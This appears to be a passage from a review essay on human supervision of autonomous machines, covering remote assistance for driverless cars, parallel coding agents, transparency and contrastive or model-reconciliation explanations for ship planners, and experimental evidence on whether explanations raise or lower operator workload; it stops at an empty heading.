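Eye tracking can show where operators look but not why, so Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, combined it with the operators' own accounts. Operators watched two robots doing separate tasks, each on three camera feeds, while the system recorded their gaze. Afterwards they replayed some of the moments when their gaze had moved between feeds, and noted why they had left the first feed and why they had gone to the second. A language model then labelled further shifts and summarised each operator's habits for the operator to review.

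Some patterns of attention were common to many people, while others varied between people and scenarios. The researchers hope designers will use profiles of these patterns to adjust how robots behave, so that a robot doing something routine does not draw attention away from one doing something risky. Participants gave their reasons for looking where they did from memory, and people do not always know why they looked at something. The study also used only two robots, which is too few to show how these habits change in a large fleet.

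### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless taxis already operate with far more vehicles per person than these experiments would suggest. On 17 February 2026, the American company Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 vehicles per agent, but the fleet includes cars that were parked, charging or under repair.

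The company's mileage gives a different estimate of the number of cars per agent. Its cars drove over four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent was on duty. If a car in service averaged 15 miles an hour, each agent covered about 23 cars.

These agents respond to requests from the cars rather than watching them. When a car meets something ambiguous, it sends a request, and whichever suitable agent is free gives advice that the car can use or reject. Waymo said in a letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had questioned seven companies about their remote staff, that advice usually arrives within seconds of a request. The cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. The agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and a specialised team deals with collisions and emergency services.

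Other companies described similar roles, with some differences:

- Aurora (2026) allows its staff to advise its driverless trucks but not to drive them. If nobody answers a request, the truck should carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.
- At Motional, a car that meets unusual traffic controls stops and proposes a plan, which an agent can approve or replace. The car still decides whether it can carry out the plan safely.
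- Tesla's staff can change a car's path. As a last resort they can also drive it remotely, at no more than 10 miles an hour.

Short interactions make a high ratio of machines to operators possible. If a car asked for help every 10 minutes and each request took 20 seconds, the simple formula would give a fan-out of 31. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in, so nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real figures. Waymo argues that the number of requests would reveal little about how well its cars drive, since so many requests need no answer. The number would still help show how heavily each agent is loaded.

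The ratio also depends on the cars, rather than the agents, detecting problems. The agents only have to understand and judge the cases the cars send them. Aurora and Waymo both stress that their vehicles can drive safely without remote help, and if that is true, there is less for a person to notice. But an agent will not hear about a mistake if the car does not flag the case as doubtful.

Even when a car requests help, the answer may be wrong. The senator's office cites a federal investigation's finding that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

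### When machines affect one another

One taxi's request for help usually has little to do with another's. Where machines do affect each other, the load can grow much faster. Sycara and Lewis borrow a notation from computer science to describe how the operator's effort depends on the number of machines, *n*. They call this *command complexity* and distinguish three classes:

| Class | Operator's effort | Example |
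|---|---|---|
| O(1), constant | The same for any number | Drawing an area on a map for a group of drones to search |
| O(*n*), linear | Proportional to the number | Setting a route for each drone |
| O(>*n*), faster than linear | More for each machine added | Timing several drones' routes so that they arrive together |

The operator's effort can stay constant only if the machines coordinate themselves. It grows linearly when the machines are independent, because each takes the same work, and a company can hire more operators as the fleet grows. In the third class, the operator has to coordinate the machines' actions. In Sycara and Lewis's example, two robots push the corners of a box. When one pushes, the box turns, so the operator has to make the other push to straighten it, then return to the first. Sycara and Lewis expect such control to be extremely difficult even with a few robots,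 although their growth curves for the three classes are hypotheses.

Each pair of interdependent ferries adds to the operator's load, and *n* ferries form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Suppose each ferry needs 10 minutes of the operator's attention an hour for itself, and each pair needs one more minute because a turn by one ferry affects the other. The last column assumes that explaining every proposal cuts the time each ferry needs for itself by a quarter.

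| Ferries | Ferries' own needs (minutes per hour) | Needs of pairs | Total | Total with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 3 | 33 | 25.5 |
| 6 | 60 | 15 | 75 | 60 |
| 12 | 120 | 66 | 186 | 156 |

Doubling the fleet from 6 to 12 ferries doubles the work that individual ferries require but more than quadruples the work that pairs require. The explanations save 23% of the operator's time with three ferries but only 16% with twelve, because each explanation describes one ferry's decision and the operator must still fit the decisions together. Even if explanations eliminated the work for individual ferries, twelve ferries would still require more than an hour of work every hour.

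An explanation could instead cover a pair of ferries, such as "Ferry 2 is slowing down because ferry 1 has turned." The supervisor might then need less than a minute for each pair, but the number of pairs would still grow just as fast.

Ferries spread out along one route, however, may affect only their nearest neighbours. Twelve ferries would then have 11 relevant pairs instead of 66, and the load would grow roughly in proportion to the number of ferries. The third class applies when each added machine can disturb more of the others, as in a crowded harbour.

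Letting the machines coordinate themselves removes that growth in load but creates other problems. Sycara and Lewis note that designers fix a self-organising swarm's behaviour in advance, which makes the swarm hard for an operator to redirect. Richard, Frase and colleagues add in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) that some behaviour appears only when software agents work together and is hard to trace to any one of them. When agents delegate tasks to one another, the consequences of a failure also follow sooner. An accurate account of each agent's reasons might therefore miss a failure in how the agents worked together.

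### Coding agents in parallel

Software developers face the same problem when they run several coding agents at once. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, September 2026) reports on interviews with 14 experienced users at a research organisation and on a tool built to help them. Most ran two to four sessions at a time, most commonly three. All said that coordinating and monitoring the agents was a burden. They forgot what they had asked an agent to do, or found that one had been waiting for an answer. Such delays are waiting time in the fan-out formula.

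Eleven of the 14 divided the work so that agents would not touch each other's output. In Sycara and Lewis's terms, they were trying to turn a problem of the third class into a linear one. One developer let agents work on the same code and spent more time reconciling their changes than the tasks would have taken in sequence. Another delegated small, isolated issues to 20 sessions.

ParallelPilot supports this strategy with a planner that identifies tasks likely to change the same file or depend on one another. It also keeps a log of each session and has a dashboard that shows which agents are running, finished or waiting for the developer.

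In the test, 16 developers each worked on two small projects for 20 minutes, one with the tool and one without. Each project had six tasks: two that changed the same file, two where one depended on the other, and two that were independent.

| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who finished all 6 | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
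| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents in use at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Agents they felt they could comfortably supervise in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

The rate of completed tasks rose by 63%, and developers reported that keeping track of the agents took less effort. The tool combined planning, logs and a dashboard, so the test cannot show how much each contributed. The planner may account for much of the improvement, since it dealt with conflicts before they reached the developer.

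Developers did not report significantly more control over the agents or more success in redirecting them. A test with only 16 people could have missed a modest improvement. But the tool mainly gave developers an overview of progress, and the researchers suggest that they also need an easy way back to the code to judge and steer an agent's work.

The tasks also left out code review, so the interaction time in this test did not include all the work of checking that the code was correct. A developer who can keep three agents busy may not be able to check everything they produce.

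## What an explanation tells the supervisor, and how it is produced

An explanation saves a supervisor time only if it gives her information she would otherwise have to work out. For the ferry operator, that might be what the software has detected, why it plans to turn rather than slow down, or where the turn will take the ferry. Human-factors researchers have listed the information a supervisor needs, and planning researchers have written programs that select a small part of it to display.

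### Transparency and explanation

A screen can show the ferry's planned track without giving a reason for it. Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* distinguishes transparency from explanation partly by timing. Transparency concerns the present and the near future, and supports situation awareness. Explanation mostly concerns the past, and is meant to improve the user's *mental model*, their idea of how the system works.

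*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, makes the same division. The committee thinks people who have to act quickly will decide mainly from the live display, and explanations will mostly prepare them for later situations. When there is time to read and think, an explanation can also affect the current decision. If the ferry operator reads a line about vessel B after docking, it may help her recognise the next tow, but it can't help her with this one.

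Explanations can come before the system acts, however. The ferry's software proposes the turn before carrying it out, so it can display its reasons with the proposal. The operator can use them only if she has enough time before the turn. Explanation and transparency also overlap in practice, because the best-known model of transparency includes the system's reasons.

### Three levels of information

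*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, sets out what a machine's display should contain to support Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

| Level | Content | On the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | "Turning to starboard to avoid vessel A" |
| 2 | Reasoning, and the constraints behind it | "Must give way to vessel A; water too shallow to port" |
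| 3 | Expected outcome, chance of success and uncertainty | "Will pass 140 metres from the nearest vessel in two minutes" |

The levels of the display are independent, unlike Endsley's, which build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator with little time may need only the proposed action and its expected outcome. They expected more information on the screen to increase workload, but thought software could offset part of the increase by calculating outcomes the operator would otherwise have to estimate. They did not expect transparency always to increase trust, because an operator who can see that a system is unreliable should trust it less.

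Some tests of the levels used a simulated robot that accompanies a squad of soldiers. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015) divided 45 college students into three groups. One group saw only the robot's status, another also saw its reasoning, and the third saw projections and uncertainty as well. The groups did not differ significantly in situation awareness or workload.

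*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes a later experiment in which each participant used four versions of the display, making small differences between versions easier to detect. When the display included projections, participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its future state better than with status and reasoning alone. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. Forecasting an action's outcome may therefore help people understand the reason for the action, as well as what comes next.

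*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) arranges similar information as answers to questions. Level 1 covers what the system did or decided, and level 2 covers why. Level 3 covers what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, and what would have to change for it to act differently. On the ferry, level 3 might include "If vessel A were half as fast, the ferry would pass ahead of it." The Army's model has no "what if" information. It also puts the machine's goals in level 1, while SAFE-AI puts them in level 2 because a goal can explain an action.

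A larger difference is that the Army's model starts with the information a machine could provide about itself, while SAFE-AI starts with a person's goals, then lists the decisions those goals require and the information needed for each decision. In Sanneman and Shah's example, an engineer and a scientist supervise a rover that is looking for water on another planet. The engineer needs to know the battery level, how much power the next drive will use, and whether enough will remain for the work at its destination. The scientist, who oversees the study of the rocks, needs mostly different details, and showing both people everything could overload them.

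Sanneman and Shah also distinguish between the load of a single message and the total load of all the messages in a given period. A supervisor can easily fit in one ten-second explanation, but if six ferries each send one every 12 minutes, reading them takes five minutes of every hour.

### Layers for ships

*Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, presents a design whose supervisor is the ferry operator's closest counterpart in this research. To find out what such a supervisor needs to know, the researchers used observations of and interviews with 11 navigators, described in van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*.

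They sorted the information by the stages of the system's work, which are acquiring data, analysing it and selecting a decision. Showing all of it at once would probably overload the supervisor, so they started with the decision and worked backwards. A supervisor is likely to want to know whether the ship can avoid the collision before asking how the system reached its answer.

The researchers illustrate this with a ship approaching another head-on. The minimum display shows the ship's planned track for the next 18 minutes and that it will give way by turning 12 degrees to starboard. With the analysis layer added, the display also marks the vessel on a collision course in red and another relevant vessel in orange, and shows where the ship has room to manoeuvre. The fullest display also identifies every vessel the system has detected and shows sensor status.

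This order suits a supervisor who doubts the decision, but it is less useful for finding the towline. The decision layer would show an ordinary turn behind vessel A. The analysis layer would mark vessel A as a risk and might show vessel B at a safe distance. The operator might have to open the last layer to see that the software had classified the barge as an independent vessel. A mistake made early in the software's processing can end up in the layer she is least likely to open.

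Navigators may also prefer displays that do not make them more active supervisors. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that participants preferred the display layers that helped them predict what would happen. But the layers did not improve situation awareness at every level, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

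### Matching information to the supervisor's job

The table matches the information in these schemes to the step of the operator's job (noticing, understanding, judging or intervening) that it should shorten.

| Information | Step | Work it should save the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Planned action | Understand | Inferring the ferry's intention from its movements |
| Detected objects and sensor status | Understand | Guessing what the software has and has not detected |
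| Reasons and constraints | Understand, judge | Reconstructing why the software ruled out other manoeuvres |
| Expected outcome and uncertainty | Judge | Estimating distances and times in her head |
| Outcome of a different action | Judge, intervene | Working out a replacement manoeuvre from nothing |

The information in the table helps little with noticing, which depends more on alarms and on how the screen directs attention. When judging, the operator must still check whether the information is true. An operator who reads that vessel B is separate traffic, for example, has to look at the radar or a camera to confirm it.

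### Contrastive explanation

People who ask why the software chose a manoeuvre usually want to know why it did one thing rather than another, not a complete account, which could fill a page. A *contrastive explanation* answers this by comparing the chosen action, called the *fact*, with a particular alternative, called the *foil*. In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) built a program that produces such comparisons for ships.

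The program relies on a planner, which is the software that chooses the route. The planner generates candidate routes by varying the ship's speed and course, simulates each one, and adds up several costs. For a route τ in a situation S, the total cost is

φ(S, τ) = Σ f(S, τ)

where the sum runs over every cost *f* in a set *F*. The planner chooses the route with the lowest total, τ*. The version in the study has seven costs, which cover the risk of collision with moving vessels, compliance with the international collision rules, departures from the planned speed and course, and changes from the previous speed and course.

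To compare τ* with a foil τ′, the program first finds the costs on which the chosen route is better:

F_exp = { f ∈ F : f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′) }

The program then reports only the cost in this set with the largest gain, f(S, τ′) − f(S, τ*). If the chosen route has a lower total than the foil, it must be better on at least one cost, so there is always a cost to report.

Suppose the ferry's planner scores each manoeuvre using three penalties. It proposes turning to starboard behind the tug. The foil, or alternative, is to slow down and let the other vessels pass ahead.

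| Cost | Turn to starboard | Slow down | Gain from turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 12 | 30 | 18 |
| Breach of collision rules | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Departure from planned speed and course | 20 | 8 | −12 |
| Total | 36 | 47 | 11 |

Turning is better on collision risk and on compliance with the rules, so these two costs make up F_exp. The program reports collision risk because the gain there is larger. A cost of 12 would not be meaningful to a navigator, so the program converts it into a distance and puts that into a prewritten sentence. The operator might read, "Turning to starboard keeps the ferry 140 metres from the nearest vessel. Slowing down would keep it 90 metres away."

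The operator reads one comparison instead of six numbers. The sentence leaves out that turning takes the ferry further from its plan, because the definition excludes every criterion on which the foil is better. To judge whether the safer distance is worth the detour, she has to look elsewhere. Jose and colleagues' screen design partly makes up for this with a table of each route's speed and course.

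The comparison would not reveal the towline either, because a contrastive explanation can show which cost favours a route but not that the planner has left out a danger. Both distances could be correct, but the planner has calculated them for two separate vessels and assigned no cost to crossing the line between them. Slowing down is the safe choice here, and the explanation gives the operator a reason to reject it.

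The result also depends on the foil. The program always compares the proposal with the original route and with an alternative that has some recognisable feature, such as a turn to port or a lower speed. From the candidate routes with that feature, it picks the one with the lowest total cost, so that the proposal is compared with the best version of the alternative. For each situation in the study, the researchers picked a feature they thought a seafarer would be likely to choose.

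The program runs the simulation forward in five-second steps to find when the planner will first depart from the autopilot's speed or course. It then displays the explanation, so the supervisor has some time to read it before the ship acts.

### Four marine officers

Jose and colleagues showed the system to four experienced officers. Each watched four simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm weather, two with one other vessel and two with two others. The officers could pause and rewind the video before accepting or declining the proposed manoeuvre. Afterwards they rated the explanations on six scales from 0 to 10 and added comments.

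They generally found the explanations useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative for comparison. They were less certain that the explanations gave them enough information to accept or refuse a manoeuvre, possibly because the screen lacked aids navigators normally have, such as electronic charts, radar plotting and live camera views.

The officers accepted 12 of the 16 proposals. Three of the four refusals came in an encounter with two vessels approaching head-on, where the officers who refused wanted to communicate with the other vessels and take an alternative that breaks a collision rule. The planner could not communicate with other vessels, so its costs could not reflect the options an agreement would allow.

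The officers rated how the explanations affected their ability to react quickly, and the researchers inferred from these ratings that the explanations added to workload, probably because there was more to take in. One officer largely ignored the text in the first encounter because the track on the map made the manoeuvre clear. Another thought that explanations could reduce reaction times when several ships were involved. The researchers concluded that explanations are most valuable in complex encounters and can add workload in simple ones.

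That conclusion is plausible, but it rests on one rating scale and a few comments. The study did not use the NASA-TLX or a secondary task, or compare the officers' work with and without explanations. The researchers also assumed that the system had perfect data on the other vessels' positions, which rules out many of the errors a supervisor would need to catch. They add that the officers may have liked the explanations partly because this kind of explanation was new to them.

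Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One considered comparisons with slowing down unnecessary, because ships rarely slow down to avoid a collision. That officer would not have needed the explanation in the ferry example.

### Model reconciliation

Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the supervisor lacks a fact that the machine has. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats this as the basic reason people need explanations. It criticises earlier planners for a "soliloquy", in which the software justifies its plan using only its own model of the task. Such a model lists the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions, along with what each action requires, changes and costs.

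Their alternative is *model reconciliation*, in which an explanation is a set of changes to the person's model that makes the machine's plan look like the best one. Let M_R be the machine's model and M_H the person's. C(π, M) is the cost of a plan π according to model M, and C*(M) is the lowest cost that any plan can achieve in that model. The machine's plan π* is optimal in its own model:

C(π*, M_R) = C*(M_R)

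The plan needs explaining if the person's model contains a cheaper one:

C(π*, M_H) > C*(M_H)

A *complete* explanation changes the person's model M_H into a model M′ in which the plan is optimal, so that C(π*, M′) = C*(M′). Every change must bring the person's model closer to the machine's. The *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of such changes that makes the plan optimal.

Suppose a ferry sails east of an island, although the operator believes the western channel takes 10 minutes and the eastern one 14. The software's model contains three facts she does not know. A speed limit adds 3 minutes in the west, an opposing current adds another 2 there, and a following current saves half a minute in the east.

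| Facts the operator learns | West (minutes) | East (minutes) | Does east look best? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 14 | No |
| Speed limit | 13 | 14 | No |
| Western current | 12 | 14 | No |
| Eastern current | 10 | 13.5 | No |
| Speed limit and western current | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Speed limit and eastern current | 13 | 13.5 | No |
| Both currents | 12 | 13.5 | No |
| All three | 15 | 13.5 | Yes |

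No single fact is enough to explain why the ferry is going east, and only one pair of facts is. The explanation is therefore "The western channel has a speed limit and a current against the ferry." There is also a current in the eastern channel, but the operator does not need to know about it to understand the choice.

The shortest explanation can stop working when the person learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a robot called Fetch, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who does not know this may see tucking in the arm as a wasted step. The shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. If the person then learns that moving also requires crouching, but not that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch automatically, she will expect a separate crouching step, and the plan will look wrong again.

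A longer explanation avoids this by stating both that moving requires crouching and that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch. The researchers call an explanation *monotonic* if no remaining difference between the two models can invalidate it. A supervisor who works with the same robot every day may prefer to read the longer explanation once.

The researchers tested the method on three standard planning problems. They simulated a person's model by randomly deleting facts from the machine's model. In two of the problems, one to three of the ten missing facts were enough to explain the plan. In the third, the explanation needed four or five of the five missing facts. Selecting facts reduces how much the supervisor has to read only if most of the differences between the two models are irrelevant to the plan.

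Finding the shortest explanation can also take too long for live supervision. In one case, the search took 18 seconds when the models differed by three facts and almost two hours when they differed by ten. Computers are faster now, but each additional difference doubles the number of combinations the search may have to consider.

No people took part in those tests. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), later studies using map displays found that people understood such explanations and thought them necessary. Sanneman and Shah note that in one of the follow-up studies, researchers asked people whether the explanations were easy to understand, but not specifically about workload.

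Model reconciliation would handle the towline differently from a contrastive explanation. Suppose the software has a record that the operator believes the tug is towing the barge. Its own model contains no towline, so the smallest change to her model that makes the turn look best might be "Vessel B is not connected to vessel A." This is false, but the operator needs to read it because it exposes the software's mistake. The method is meant to correct the person's model, but Chakraborti and colleagues note that she could try to correct the machine's instead. The danger is that she will believe the text and doubt what she saw.

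### What the software must know about the supervisor

Both methods leave information out to limit the supervisor's load. The program for ships reports one cost per comparison, and model reconciliation looks for the fewest facts. *RADAR-X* (2020), which describes a planning tool that uses minimal explanations, presents removing irrelevant information as a way to reduce cognitive load.

But the shortest explanation is not always the most useful. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that several explanations can be equally short, and that people value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. Sanneman and Shah cite a 2013 study that found completeness mattered more than brevity for people's accuracy and trust.

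Choosing the right things to leave out requires some information about what the supervisor is thinking. A contrastive explanation requires the alternative she is considering, and the most direct way to get it is to let her specify it. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that turns a question such as "Why not go west?" into an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner can then produce a plan that goes west, for comparison with the original. This avoids guessing, but asking takes time, and a supervisor may sense that something is wrong without having an alternative in mind.

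Model reconciliation requires much more. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the software already had the person's model, in the same formal language as its own, and that the person could work out the best plan from that model as well as the planner could. Neither assumption is realistic for an operator with two minutes to decide. The researchers acknowledged that software would have to learn the person's model, and that the learned model might differ from the machine's in form and level of detail.

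*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* also questions the reliance on optimal plans. A hybrid system, such as a ferry, combines quantities that change continuously, like speed, with discrete choices, like which channel to take. Optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case. An explanation that proves a plan is the best may therefore be unavailable, even for a good plan.

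A wrong guess about the supervisor's knowledge can make an explanation useless. If the software assumes the operator already knows about the speed limit, it will mention only the western current, and going east will still look like a mistake to her. Such errors become more likely as she supervises more ferries, because what she knows about each one depends on when she last looked at it. The National Academies committee suggests that AI systems may need to maintain a model of the person receiving the explanation, and that explanations may need to be dialogues, as they often are between people.

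Both methods also need a planner with explicit costs or an explicit model of the task. The software can then build the explanation from the same numbers or facts that determined the plan. Neural networks that steer directly from camera images have no list of named costs to compare, and neither do the language models behind most software agents. Users of those agents usually see a record of the agent's steps and stated reasons instead.

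## Whether explanations raise or lower workload

The second premise in the case for explanation is that reading an explanation takes a supervisor less effort than working out the same thing unaided. That is plausible, but reading it could also take more effort. *Robot Transparency and Anthropomorphic Attribute Effects on Human–Robot Interactions* notes that a robot can spare people some guesswork by reporting the cause of an abnormal condition on the road, but that long descriptions and elaborate animations take effort to process. The ferry operator might read the line about vessel B and then compare the radar tracks anyway.

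### What two reviews found

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) reviewed the experiments on this question in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. They selected 17 of 1,575 papers that compared displays showing more or less about how an automated system worked, in fields where mistakes can endanger people. About half of the 17 concerned military tasks, such as supervising drones.

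Workload fell with more information in four papers, rose in two, and did not change in the others that reported it. The result depended partly on what participants had to do.

| Participants' job | Papers | Workload with more information |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse the system's proposals | 6 | No change found |
| Supervise the system and step in when needed | 5 | Lower in three, higher in one |
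| Only monitor the system | 6 | Lower in one, higher in one |

The first row is the closest to the ferry operator's job, and there the extra information seems to have cost people little.

Neither of the two increases is strong evidence of overload. In one experiment, people's eyes rested longer on a display with more symbols, which may mean they were thinking harder or only that there was more to look at. In the other, NASA-TLX scores rose mainly on the physical demand scale. The researchers suspected that participants had counted the extra reading as physical work.

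The decreases in workload also need careful interpretation. In one of the four papers, workload fell when an automated wingman told pilots that it intended to support them and correct their errors. That message may have reassured the pilots without explaining any particular action.

A finding of "no change" is also weak evidence when the experiment is small. The 17 papers had between 10 and 176 participants, and many reported too few statistics for the reviewers to combine their results into one estimate. Counting how many papers found a change gives a study of 10 people the same weight as one of 176. Twelve of the papers used students or other people who did not do the job professionally.

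*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact on Key Human-Autonomy Teaming Variables* (Bhaskara, 2017), an earlier review for the Australian defence department, reached a similar result from less evidence. It found five studies. Three measured workload with the NASA-TLX, and none of them found a change. One of the three was Mercado, Rupp and colleagues' *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), in which people chose between plans for uninhabited vehicles. Three studies timed people's responses, and one of these found a delay. Its participants, who were guiding soldiers along a route, spent longer at each checkpoint when the display included the system's reasoning.

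The two reviews share some experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Bhaskara also pointed out that nobody had tested whether the benefits of extra information would persist under time pressure or additional work.

### Navigators and air traffic controllers

The experiment most similar to the ferry case tested 34 professional navigators. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked them to interpret the display of a system that steers ships clear of collisions and shallow water. The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex, and four levels of transparency, which differed in how much the display showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

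With more information, the navigators had better situation awareness and did not report a higher workload. But when the display also showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand its decisions and planned actions.

Complex traffic lowered awareness and raised workload and comprehension time. But greater transparency cancelled out the effect of complexity on how well people understood the system's reasoning. The marine officers who tested contrastive explanations similarly felt that explanations are most useful in complicated encounters.

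The unchanged workload is compatible with the longer reading time because a questionnaire measures how demanding a task felt, and people can work at the same intensity for longer. If the ferry operator takes 50 seconds to understand one display and 40 to understand another, she may rate them equally demanding even though the first takes a quarter more of her time for each proposal. The extra time may be worth spending to understand the turn when she has one ferry and several minutes to spare, but with six ferries it lengthens the queue. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to be careful about using such displays where time is critical.

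Air traffic controllers provide some of the better evidence that an explanation can reduce effort. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, recruited 11 experts with an average of 15 years' experience and 10 students near the end of their training. An algorithm proposed new routes for aircraft that would otherwise come too close together. It scored each set of routes on how long any conflict lasted, how long the routes were and how many changes of direction they required. Participants saw its proposals either with a heatmap, which used colour to explain the result, or with no explanation.

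Workload, estimated from the brain's electrical activity, was lower with the heatmaps for both experts and students. Participants were also more willing to use the system. The workload estimate does not depend on people's own reports, but it cannot distinguish a controller who found the answer more easily from one who stopped looking for it.

Cartocci and colleagues also describe earlier research in which controllers valued explanations when they disagreed with the system's advice or had to document a decision. When the advice matched what they expected, an explanation was often unnecessary and could add to their workload. If the ferry operator already knows that the ferry should pass behind the tug, reading a paragraph that justifies this does not reduce her workload.

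### When there is other work to do

Supervisors usually have to follow the machine and the world it acts on at the same time. Nuclear plant operators, for example, have to know what the automation is doing and what is happening to pressures and temperatures. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale control-room simulator.

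The first two concerned small automatic devices around the plant, such as controllers and protective systems. The new displays showed each device's activity beside the equipment it controlled. Separate screens gave details, and the system also used spoken messages. According to the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with this information rated their tasks as less complex, responded faster to faults and were better at detecting when the process departed from normal.

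In the third experiment, the automation ran whole procedures by itself, including a cold start-up of the plant. The new displays let crews look up its current step, next actions and history instead of inferring what it was doing from the plant's readings. Crews reported no difference in workload or situation awareness, even though the displays should have saved them a lot of work. With the displays, they also detected fewer process deviations and checked system information less often.

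One possible reason is that crews could not watch the plant and the automation at once, and the separate displays drew their attention away from the plant. However, the automation in the third experiment did more than in the others, and the information about it was on dedicated screens, so it is unclear whether the same information would have helped if the designers had put it beside the pressure and temperature readings. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about assuming that transparency has the same benefits for automation that acts like an agent, as the ferry's does.

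When one person supervises several machines, explanations can also compete for that person's attention. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed recordings of simulated drone missions to 26 students from a course on drone software. When a drone changed its behaviour, a box appeared with the action, the reason and the changes to its flight. A drone that detected mist, for example, would fly lower and slower to see better. The students described what they thought was happening. When several events occurred at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all.

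The exercise had no group without explanations, so the figure does not measure how much the explanations added to students' difficulties. Some students might have lost track of simultaneous events whatever was on the screen. The figure does show that these explanations were not enough to let most students keep up.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang redesigned the display so that a full explanation appears only when a drone's confidence in its decision is below a threshold. Otherwise, a coloured border shows that the drone is acting on its own. The operator has less to read but, as with the driverless cars' requests for help, gets the least information about mistakes the software makes confidently. In one scenario, a drone mistook a ball for a person and began to follow it.

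Shorter messages have done better. In two of the papers in which van de Merwe and colleagues found lower workload, people supervised several drones while searching for targets, and the drones reported what they could and could not do. One message asked the operator to control the drone's height and speed and added that the drone could follow its route by itself, so the operator did not have to work out which part of the job was hers.

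The content of a short message also matters. A 2015 driving study by Koo and colleagues examined "how" and "why" messages about a car's automatic actions. On the ferry, "turning to starboard" would be a "how" message and "tug ahead" a "why" message. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang report that Koo and colleagues found explaining why was essential for maintaining good driving performance. Good performance doesn't necessarily mean low workload, though, because a driver can keep driving well by working harder.

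The clearest evidence that transparency can increase workload comes from a study of 24 US Army pilots, *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025). The pilots did four computer tasks at once while a program estimated their workload and could automate a task when it rose. Each pilot worked under four conditions, in which the display either showed or hid the automation's state and reasons, and either the pilot or the program decided when to automate a task.

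The transparent display raised workload, contrary to what the researchers had expected (p = .002), and the effect was large by the usual conventions (η² = .35). With it, pilots managed multiple tasks less efficiently and monitored the system less well. When the automation's reasons were hidden, they understood the situation better and were better at predicting what would come next (p = .005). Pilots did best overall with hidden reasons and a choice about handovers, and worst with visible reasons and forced handovers.

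Vogl and colleagues recommend hiding the reasons by default and letting pilots call them up. This is sensible for a cockpit like theirs, where the explanations covered why the program was taking over a task, and a pilot did not need that information to fly. The ferry operator, however, needs to know how the software has interpreted the tug and the barge. The study does not show whether hiding this interpretation would lower her workload without making her decisions worse.

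Existing workload can also affect whether people use an explanation at all. In *The Effect of Workload and Task Priority on Multitasking Performance and Reliance*, Alami, El Iskandarani and Riggs (2025) gave 30 people a set of drone-control tasks, with an AI system that assisted with one of them. The system could explain its alerts with basic information about what it had perceived. The researchers varied the workload (low, medium or high) and the priority of the assisted task (low or high).

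As workload rose, people performed worse on the assisted task and relied on the system more, especially when the task had low priority. They checked a smaller share of its alerts, even though many were false. But their use of explanations changed only with the task's priority.

In this experiment, busier people didn't turn to the explanations more, though explanations are often supposed to help most when a supervisor is overloaded. They saved time by checking less, and the explanations did not prevent this. An operator with six ferries may do the same with any ferry she considers safe. Relying on the system was not always a mistake, since such a system is meant to take on some of the supervisor's work.

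### The transparency paradox

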